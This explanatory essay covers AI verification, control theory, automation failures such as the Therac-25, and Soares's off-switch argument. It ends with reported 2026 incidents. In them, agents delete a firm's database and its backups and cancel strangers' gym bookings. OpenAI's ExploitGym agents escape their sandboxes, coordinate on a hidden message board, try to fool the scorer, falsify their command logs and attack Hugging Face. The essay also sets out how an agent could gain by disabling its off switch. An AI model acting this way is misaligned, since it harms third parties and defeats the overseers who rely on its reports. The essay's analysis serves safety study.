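Builders can choose to run only the AI systems they can verify, so they do not have to verify every possible one. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly thinks people would have almost no chance of working out how to control a highly intelligent machine from outer space, but that fortunately they get to design the machine themselves. Other engineers already work this way. Paris's driverless Métro line 14, which opened in 1998, runs on software whose safety-critical parts the builders proved correct before it carried passengers.

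Yampolskiy replies that this is unlikely to happen with AI. He notes that a leading machine learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there may attract 100. Even counting each safety researcher as ten times as productive as the others, he estimates only about a 9 per cent chance that the first general AI will be designed with safety in mind, and a 91 per cent chance that people will face "an arbitrary AI". Conference attendance is a poor guide to who builds the most powerful systems or what rules they work under. He also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem, where it means that a checker must handle every possible program. A careless company's AI would still be one particular program, so the theorem would not rule out a proof about it. Yampolskiy notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

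Even so, a neural network that nobody designed for verification may be far too difficult to verify in practice. The basic method is simple. In the small network with weights of 0.54 and −0.18, if the first input can be anything from 1.9 to 2.1 and the second anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the lowest possible output is 0.54 × 1.9 − 0.18 × 1.1, or 0.828, and the highest is 0.54 × 2.1 − 0.18 × 0.9, or 0.972. These two calculations prove that the output stays within those limits for all of the infinitely many inputs in the given ranges.

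In a deep network the bounds usually widen from layer to layer, because the calculation ignores how the values are related. If *x* lies between 1.9 and 2.1, this method puts *x* − *x* between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always 0. More exact methods track these relationships, but many networks contain units that switch between two rules depending on their input. With *n* such units, a proof using these methods may have to cover up to 2ⁿ combinations of rules.

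In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an exact method to check 45 networks, each with 300 units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved several useful properties, such as that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, and found one property that failed. Researchers have since worked on much larger networks, but with much narrower claims. By 2022 tools in an annual verification competition could answer some questions about an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A typical question is whether any very small change to the pixels of one picture could change the label the classifier gives it. The answer applies only to that picture and does not show that the original label was right.

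So far, researchers have proved only limited guarantees about language models. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny models that pick the largest number in a short list. The better the researchers understood how a model worked, the shorter their proofs could be, so progress in interpretability could also make verification easier. Aounon Kumar and colleagues (2023) devised a defense against attackers who add a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. Their method runs the filter again after deleting one word from the end, then two, and so on, and blocks the request if any version looks harmful. If the nonsense is no longer than the maximum number of words deleted, one version will be the original request, so the attack cannot hide any request that the filter would have caught without it. This guarantee holds however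 large the language model is, but it covers only one kind of attack, and the filter can still be wrong about which requests are harmful.

None of this proves that a large language model will not do harm. Such a proof would need a formal definition of harm, covering medical advice as well as computer code, and nobody has written one. A company that insisted on full verification would therefore have to give up large language models, at least for now, along with most of what people use them for, and might lose business to competitors that did not. Yampolskiy points out that someone could also copy a verified system, remove its safeguards and distribute the result.

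Engineers can instead verify a small program that limits what the AI model can do, which is easier than verifying the model itself. Suppose a model recommends doses for an insulin pump, and a short program between the model and the pump refuses any dose that would take the day's total above a limit set by a doctor. Engineers could prove that the pump never exceeds the limit, whatever the model recommends, without examining its weights. The patient could still come to harm from too little insulin, or from a dose below the limit at the wrong time. Each further danger needs another rule, which someone has to think of and state precisely. Writing such rules is feasible for doses, speeds and payments, but much less so for an AI agent with a web browser and a broad instruction.

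AI may also reduce the work needed to write proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved difficult problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs that a computer could check. If AI models can write such proofs about ordinary software, a proof like the one for seL4 might take far less than 20 person-years. People would not need to trust the model that wrote the proof, since the checker would reject any invalid step. They would still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

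## Can a system be controlled without being understood?

Engineers can put a dose limit on an insulin pump without understanding the AI model that runs it, just as bakers managed their dough without knowing about yeast. In both cases people know which harm they want to avoid, and they can act before it happens. The apprentice knows he doesn't want a flood, but he may not have time to prevent it.

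### How much time there is

Suppose that harm builds up at a steady rate *r*, that people take a time *d* to notice it and a further time *s* to stop it, and that they can put up with a total amount *M*, their margin. They act too late if

*r*(*d* + *s*) > *M*

Suppose the broom spills 20 litres a minute once the bath is full, and the floor can take 300 litres before the ceiling below collapses. The apprentice takes four minutes to notice and another six to find the stopping word in his master's books, so 200 litres spill and the ceiling holds. If the broom worked twice as fast, 400 litres would spill and the ceiling would collapse, even though the apprentice knew just as much about magic.

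What the apprentice does while he looks for the word also matters. If he splits the slower broom with an axe as soon as he notices the water, he gets 20 litres a minute for four minutes and 40 for the next six, or 320 litres in total. That is 120 litres more than if he had left the broom alone and kept reading.

The fastest safe rate is the margin divided by the total delay, which here is 300/10, or 30 litres a minute. Understanding helps mainly by shortening the delays, because someone who knows how a system normally behaves notices trouble sooner and has a better idea of what to do. But the apprentice could also have given the broom a smaller jug, or put a drain in the floor to increase the margin.

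The formula is hard to use in practice. People find *d* especially hard to estimate because they don't know about the problems they haven't noticed. The rate may also grow, and a machine with a reason to avoid being stopped might lengthen either delay.

### What operators can steer and what they can see

Control engineers have exact tests for whether someone can steer a system and whether they can tell what state it is in. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer, introduced the two ideas around 1960. A system is controllable if its inputs can bring it to any chosen state, and observable if its outputs reveal its internal state. (In debates about AI, "controllability" usually means something looser, namely whether people can keep a system to their purposes.)

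Take two water tanks, one above the other. Each minute, half the water in the upper tank runs into the lower one, and half the water in the lower tank drains away. A pump adds water to the upper tank:

next upper level = 0.5 × upper level + water pumped

next lower level = 0.5 × upper level + 0.5 × lower level

Engineers write this as *x*(next) = *Ax* + *Bu*. Here *x* is the list of levels, *u* is the amount pumped, *A* is a table of how the levels change by themselves, and *B* records where the pump acts. For a system with *n* levels, Kalman's test looks at the lists

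*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*

*B* is the immediate effect of pumping one litre, *AB* is the effect a minute later, and so on. The system is controllable if these lists contain *n* independent directions, meaning that the table they form has rank *n*.

With the pump on the upper tank, *B* is (1, 0) and *AB* is (0.5, 0.5). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the operator can reach any pair of levels. For example, if both tanks start empty, pumping 40 litres in the first minute and 10 in the second leaves 30 litres in the upper tank and 20 in the lower. If the operator moves the pump to the lower tank, *B* becomes (0, 1) and *AB* becomes (0, 0.5). *AB* is now a multiple of *B*, so the rank is only 1. Pumping cannot affect the level in the upper tank, because water does not flow up to it from the lower one.

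The test for observability works the same way, with a gauge in place of the pump. Suppose a gauge on the lower tank reads 20 litres and, after a minute without pumping, 25. Only 10 of the original 20 litres are left, so the other 15 came from the upper tank, which must have held 30. A gauge on the upper tank gives no information about the lower one.

| | Gauge on lower tank | Gauge on upper tank |
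|---|---|---|
| **Pump on upper tank** | The operator can steer and see both levels. | The operator can steer both levels but cannot see the lower one. |
| **Pump on lower tank** | The operator can see both levels but cannot steer the upper one. | The operator can steer only the lower level and see only the upper one. |

Being unable to steer part of a system is sometimes harmless. The upper tank loses half its water every minute, so it soon empties on its own. If a stream fed it faster than it could drain, it would overflow, and the operator could not stop it with a pump on the lower tank. The test also does not account for the strength of the pump. To have 20 litres in the lower tank and none in the upper after two minutes, the operator would have to pump 40 litres in and then 20 back out.

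Controllability in this sense does not make a system safe either. Aman Bhargava and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023 and found that a short prompt could sometimes turn a model's least likely next token into its most likely one. A model that responds so strongly to its input is easy to steer, for an attacker as much as for its owner.

These tests are hard to use on an AI system mainly because they require a model of the system. The engineer has to know *A* and *B* already, which means understanding how the levels change and what the pump does. A neural network's weights supply exact equations, but not in terms of states that matter to people, such as "about to delete the customer's files".

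### Control with very little knowledge

A thermostat controls a room's temperature without equations for how the room heats and cools. It turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. It does not need to represent the thickness of the walls or the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects for their effects on it.

It does depend on the installer getting two facts right, though: the direction of the effect and the delay. If an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it will cool a cold room, and the colder the room gets, the longer the cooling will run. Delay can also cause trouble. For example, a change at a shower tap may take a while to affect the water. If the water is 10 degrees too cold and the bather corrects at each step by the full error felt one step earlier, the water becomes exactly right,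 then 10 degrees too hot for two steps, then right again, then 10 degrees too cold, and the cycle repeats forever. If the bather corrects by only a quarter of that error each time, the water goes from 10 degrees too cold to 7.5, 5 and about 3, and eventually settles at the right temperature. People who know little about a system can often control it by making small changes and waiting, but this is slow, and the delay formula limits how slow they can be.

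W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, stated another limit in 1956, the law of requisite variety. Suppose six different disturbances can hit a system and its operator has three possible responses. Suppose also that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then each response can produce the desired outcome for at most one disturbance, and three of the six will end badly whatever the operator does. In general, under this condition:

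number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The law applies to what an operator or device will actually do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "effective" variety and distinguishes it from the variety a system has in principle. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard is no use in one if someone has set it never to run at full power. Responses must also be timely. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable.

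People can sometimes control a machine with more options than they have, because the condition about outcomes in Ashby's law does not always hold. Switching off a computer ends every program running on it in the same way, so one response deals with any number of disturbances. A person with a switch can therefore control a system far more complicated than they are, if "off" is an acceptable outcome. It is not acceptable for an aircraft in flight, so the crew needs a suitable response to each kind of trouble.

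Roger Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Chin and colleagues take this to mean that any decision-maker, human or machine, needs a good model of what it is trying to influence. The proof shows only that, among the best-performing regulators, the simplest always respond in the same way to the same state of the system. A thermostat meets this requirement with two responses. Under the theorem, the model can be in the device rather than in anyone's head, so a control system can work well even if its owners don't know why. They still need some way to find out when it stops working, and designers commonly give that job to a human supervisor.

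### People as the safeguard

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising an automated system is so difficult. In factories, power stations and aircraft, designers often automated a process because they considered human operators unreliable, then left those operators the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate. Those tasks were usually watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

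People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on such a task for more than about half an hour. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so operators see no trend until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

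Even an alert supervisor may be unable to judge what the machine is doing, and Bainbridge called the supervisor's job "an impossible task". If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check them as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

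Taking over is harder still. An operator who has only watched for months loses the fine timing that comes with practice, and something is probably wrong with the process when they take over, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. She worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by working manually, and that the next generation would have no chance to learn them.

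Later research supports much of this but suggests that some skills last longer than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still fly by hand reasonably well after years of using automation, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. In a 2017 driving simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that people under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. A system designed for the average driver would therefore give slower drivers too little time to take over.

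An airline crew faced such a takeover on Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within a minute, and the engines and controls worked throughout. However, one of the pilots had pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew had the means to recover, but they never worked out that the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

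Bainbridge did not conclude that engineers should stop automating, and airliners have become much safer as they have become more automated. Her advice depends on how fast a process can go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. People can do it if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. If a failure takes only seconds, engineers need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they cannot build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators also need regular practice, by hand or on a simulator. The best automated systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies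 persist.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for safety protections that earlier machines had in hardware. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

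The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using roughly 100 times the current of an electron treatment, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The great danger was that the strong beam might come on without the target and filter in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, prevented this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds, as when a microwave oven will not run with its door open. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards on the Therac-25 because a computer could check the turntable.

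In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it missed changes made during most of that time. As a result, one routine set the beam for X-rays while another positioned the turntable for electrons, and the software apparently didn't check that the two agreed. The patient was supposed to receive a radiation dose of 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. Even at the lower figure, he would have received the full prescribed dose in about a hundredth of a second, but the automatic cut-off took about 0.3 seconds because it required three high readings in a row.

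The operator could not have stopped the first overdose, and what she saw and had been told gave her reason to continue. The beam had overwhelmed the detectors, so the screen showed a dose far below the one she had requested. The error message was "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and at another clinic a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Her instructors had told her that it had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio link was broken. She pressed the key to proceed, the machine fired again as the patient was getting up from the table, and he died five months later.

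The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses on his Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students began using it. After he heard about the Texas accidents, he found that certain ways of editing the treatment data caused this. The students had been triggering the fault for as long as the centre had owned the machine, but the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault blew fuses instead of injuring patients.

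Those circuits worked even though nobody knew about the bug, but they also helped to hide it. Because patients came to no harm, users had little reason to investigate, and a good safety record can make software look better than it is. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without giving a reason for the figure.

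AECL at first repaired the machine one suspected cause at a time. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers blamed a faulty switch, although they could not reproduce the fault, and the company claimed that the repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different bug. The program added one to a counter each time it ran its set-up routine, and it skipped checking the turntable if the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment.

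The final corrections included an independent circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that his agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent catastrophic results. He could justify that confidence without fully understanding the program because the agency understood the danger.

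Such independent protection has become harder to find. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents became widely known, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Safeguards that need little understanding

The single-pulse circuit reduced *s*, the time needed to stop the harm. Other common safeguards change other parts of the delay formula, and each requires its designers to know something different:

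| Safeguard | Example | What it changes | What its designers must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on rate | A cap on payments per hour | Lowers *r* | How fast the harm builds up | The system runs in many copies, each within its cap |
| Limit on scope | A bank card with £200 on it | Caps the total harm | What the system could damage | The system needs wide access to be useful |
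| Physical interlock | A circuit that cuts off a beam | Lowers *s* | Which condition is dangerous | Its sensor breaks, or someone bypasses it |
| Staged release | An update that goes to 1 per cent of users first | Lowers *r* at the start | What early signs of trouble look like | The fault is rare or takes months to appear |
| Reversible actions | A deleted-files folder | Raises *M* | Which effects they can really undo | Someone has already read or copied the secret |

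A limit on scope depends least on someone noticing a problem quickly. If a thief steals a card with only £200 on it, the owner can lose no more than £200, even if they never notice. But an agent with a £200 budget can still send a damaging e-mail, so the limit has to cover the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

Staged release works well for common faults and poorly for rare ones. Suppose a company has a million users and tries an update on 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 will probably show up about ten times in the trial, and the company can stop the release before the fault reaches another 990 people. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of affecting nobody in the trial. That may be acceptable for a minor fault such as a misplaced button, but it is a serious problem if the fault could kill someone.

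On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers around the world without trying it on a small group first. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing the update did not fix them. Many could not run long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The crashes appeared almost at once, so a trial on a small group would very probably have revealed the fault.

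These safeguards work best in combination, provided they don't all depend on the same thing. A limit that the main program enforces on itself will fail if that program fails, which is roughly what happened with the Therac-25. Safeguards also obstruct some legitimate use. A payment system with a low cap delays honest customers, and if it does so often, someone will want to raise the cap. Even the limit that Knight Capital's router lacked would have had to be high enough to allow ordinary trading.

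### What does it mean to lose control?

People who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether a company has lost control of its AI system. Chin and colleagues argue that much of the debate about AI never defines the control that people might lose. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do. Someone can also control a thing without getting what they need from it, as when a farmer controls his fields and has a good harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

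This definition shifts the question from the machine to what people want from it. People might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling every AI system, just as a shepherd with a dog can bring a flock home without directing each sheep. They can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine. No AI system has taken over these courts, but their judges can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts.

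The paper lists four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They need a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts. The loop needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with whatever disturbs it. The goals of any parts or helpers must also fit the overall goal well enough. Understanding is not listed as a separate requirement, but the loop depends on it to some degree, since good decisions require some model of what they will affect.

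The apprentice can set and change his own goals, since he first wants water and then wants it to stop. His control loop fails when he tries to act, because he does not know the word that stops the broom. He also lacks variety, with only threats and an axe to use. The broom's task served his purpose while the bath was filling but now works against it. The same flood therefore counts as three kinds of failure. Chin and colleagues accept that their categories overlap and can describe the same event in different ways. Their list helps people check for omissions, but it does not identify which fault to repair.

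Control always belongs to someone and concerns a particular goal. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle refunds and has dismissed the staff who used to do it. The company can switch the agent off at any moment, so it controls whether the agent runs. But if the agent starts approving false claims, the company can't stop it without also stopping refunds to honest customers. One person may say the company is in control because it has a switch, and another that it has lost control because using the switch would halt all refunds. Both can be right, because they are talking about different goals. Specifying who controls what also clears up part of the argument over whether AI laboratories can still shut down their models.

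If control means achieving the goals one sets, however, people can keep it by wanting less. A prisoner who wants only what the guards allow would count as being in control. Chin and colleagues try to avoid this by treating it as a failure when someone replaces a good goal with a worse one that threatens their higher aims. This works while the person still has those higher aims, but it does not help much if the aims themselves change, for example because people have gradually come to want whatever their AI systems provide.

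A definition cannot settle disputes about facts either. Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody could control a superintelligence, and someone who adopts the new definition can still ask whether people could reliably achieve anything that such a machine opposed. Chin and colleagues also let what counts as reliable depend on the context. A shop may be satisfied with an agent that gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, but no hospital would accept a radiation machine that burned one patient in 1,000.

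## Do AI agents go beyond what they were asked to do?

An off switch protects people only if the system does nothing to stop them from using it. In 2017 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a capable enough machine would have a reason to interfere with its switch, even if its job was as harmless as filling a cauldron. He took the example from Mickey Mouse's broom. In 2026 AI agents went well beyond their tasks in several documented cases, but people disagree about whether they did so for the reason Soares gave.

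### Soares's broom

In the talk that became MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares turned the fable into a program. Mickey writes a scoring rule that gives the broom 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the result of each available action and picks one with a high expected score. Since the only scores are 1 and 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

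Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and the program puts that probability at 99.9 per cent. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Suppose also that another bucket would raise the probability to 99.95 per cent. The gain is

0.9995 − 0.999 = 0.0005

The gain from fetching another bucket is tiny, but the score has no penalty for fetching it, so the program does. The same reasoning then applies to the next bucket.

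Soares also gave scores to other things Mickey cares about, such as −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. If the extra bucket has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding the workshop, it lowers Mickey's score by 0.1 on average, 200 times as much as it adds. Mickey could deduct 0.001 from the broom's score for every bucket, and it would stop at 99.9 per cent. But the broom would still take any other step that made a full cauldron more likely, such as locking the door so nobody could bail the water out.

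Disabling the off switch is a step of this kind. Suppose the cauldron is half full. If the broom keeps working, the cauldron will be full with a probability of 0.999. If Mickey switches the broom off, there is a 0.1 chance that somebody else will finish the job. If the program expects him to use the switch with a probability of 5 per cent, its expected score is

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.954

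If the broom disables the switch first, its expected score rises by 0.045 to 0.999, a gain 90 times as large as the one from the extra bucket. The broom doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because being switched off affects its score only through the effect on the cauldron.

Mickey might fix this by giving the broom a point for shutting down when he presses the button. The broom then has a reason to influence whether he presses it. If it would succeed at filling the cauldron with a probability of 0.9 and at shutting down with a probability of 0.99, its expected score is higher when he presses the button, so it gains by alarming him into doing so. Mickey could cancel this advantage by subtracting 0.09 from its score whenever he presses the button. Both outcomes are then worth 0.9, and the broom has no reason to press the button or to stop him from pressing it, but it also has no reason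 to keep the button working. Soares pointed out that such a system would readily let someone delete the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignored the button.

In 2017 he knew of no scoring rule that let the operator use the off button, gave the system no reason to interfere, and gave it a reason to keep the button working. He concluded that designers would have to do extra work to let people switch off a capable machine, not that it was impossible.

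Like Arthur Samuel, Soares holds that a program only follows the instructions people start it with. He told Nautilus, in *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”* (2018), that Mickey gets into trouble because the broom does its task too well, not because it rebels.

### Knowing what people mean

Mickey's broom follows a two-line scoring rule, whereas people now give AI models instructions in ordinary language. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can tell that someone who asks for a full cauldron does not want a flood. On this view, the problem should shrink as models improve, because a better model is better at guessing what people leave unsaid. When a current model gives a sensible answer to a vague request, that is some evidence for this.

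The usual reply is that a system can understand what someone wants without acting on it. The broom needs some understanding of Mickey to estimate the chance that he will reach for the switch. His dislike of floods affects that estimate, but it does not change the broom's score. A better understanding of him would make the estimate more accurate and help the broom stop him.

No one can read a score off a trained model, so whether its understanding guides its actions depends on what training has produced. Soares told Nautilus that he largely expected training to fail if developers simply rewarded good behaviour and punished bad. He compared this to natural selection, which for millions of years favoured genes that left more descendants but still produced people who use birth control.

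If agents overstep because they misunderstand, their written reasoning should show no sign that they know they are overstepping, but if they overstep because their aims are faulty, they may write that an action is forbidden and then take it.

### A database and a gym class

Schneier and Raghavan recount that in April 2026 a coding agent doing a routine task at a start-up ran into a problem, tried to solve it, and soon deleted the company's database and all of its backups. Switching the agent off would not have brought the data back. Backups can't help a company recover from an agent's mistake if the agent can delete them too.

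Schneier and Raghavan also describe a case reported in August in which a user asked an agent to get him into a full gym class. The agent worked out how to cancel other people's reservations and booked him a place.

The gym booking is much closer to Soares's broom. Cancelling the reservations helped the agent do what the user had asked, but it harmed people whose interests his request had not mentioned. Deleting the database helped nobody, and looks more like the apprentice's axe or the attempted repair at Knight Capital, in which someone trying to fix a fault made it much worse.

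### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

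The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most neither used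 the board nor took part in the attack.

The agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. ExploitGym was not meant to include such tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, to learn how the scorer worked, and to falsify the records of their actions. OpenAI's version of the test did not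 include the check they were trying to fool, so none of this could have improved their scores.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking there for records of other attempts at ExploitGym, which might show how the scorer judged those attempts. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

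Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers mattered less. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and so no answer to steal, but they were still trying to get a pass. An early report in Fortune (2026), published in July, gave a simpler motive. It said the agents were looking for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

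In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents gave other reasons for joining, such as finding a solution to their own task or getting access that the whole group could use.

### What the agents wrote

The agents' reasoning shows that many of them knew they were going too far. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, since its instructions covered only the test program. It paused, but when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, it took this as permission. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack although they realised it was unethical and outside their task.

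This is strong evidence that the agents had not misunderstood their instructions. Stating the limits more clearly might have helped a little, but the agents had already worked out roughly where the limits were.

Some agents did stop. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. When one agent suggested e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would manipulate a real person without consent. But refusals were rare once the attack was under way. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

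This evidence has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI models to read them, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5 per cent of the attack. They could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

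The transcripts were also not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7 per cent, an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler cases. Earlier experiments with hints also showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour. When an agent writes that an action is forbidden, it probably does represent the action as forbidden in some sense, but it is harder to be sure that the reason it gives for going ahead is the real one.

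### Nine weeks of warnings

OpenAI did not discover the attack until it was over, although its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

| 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of a shared internal service | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that nobody needed to stop it |
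| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 10–13 July | Obtained access to Hugging Face and attacked it | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the attack three days later |
| 19–21 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research machines | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect them to the attack and disclose its role |

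The agents first moved towards this behaviour on 8 May, when one tried to reach the internet during training because its task depended on files it could not open. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed the later warnings or failed to act on them.

In the delay formula, *d* is the time people take to notice a problem. It was 11 days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the alert on 19 July, and stopping the tests took about another day. But the people who investigated the June alert had already noticed that agents were using the service as a message board. They didn't think it serious enough to stop the tests, and the leaders who handled the outage a week later didn't know how significant the messages were. So for the formula to be useful, *d* has to run until someone who can stop the system realises that they should.

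The attack ended mostly because of luck and the victim's own defences. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and nobody has explained why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI was still finding and shutting down copies of the research model's family on 29 July.

OpenAI estimates that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the estimate is a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. The June alert also shows that alerting people may not be enough. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity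 if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they no longer need to understand the problem before stopping the activity.

### Other laboratories

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several cases. By mid-August the AI companies Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot had reported that their models had broken out of containment more than once, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026). The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic's agents had escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, much as OpenAI's had.

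Such cases are hard to interpret without knowing what environment the agent thought it was in. An agent told to attack a practice target may mistake a real company for part of the exercise, in which case correctly isolating the test would have prevented the harm. That mistake does not explain the behavior of the OpenAI agents that wrote about attacking an outside company.

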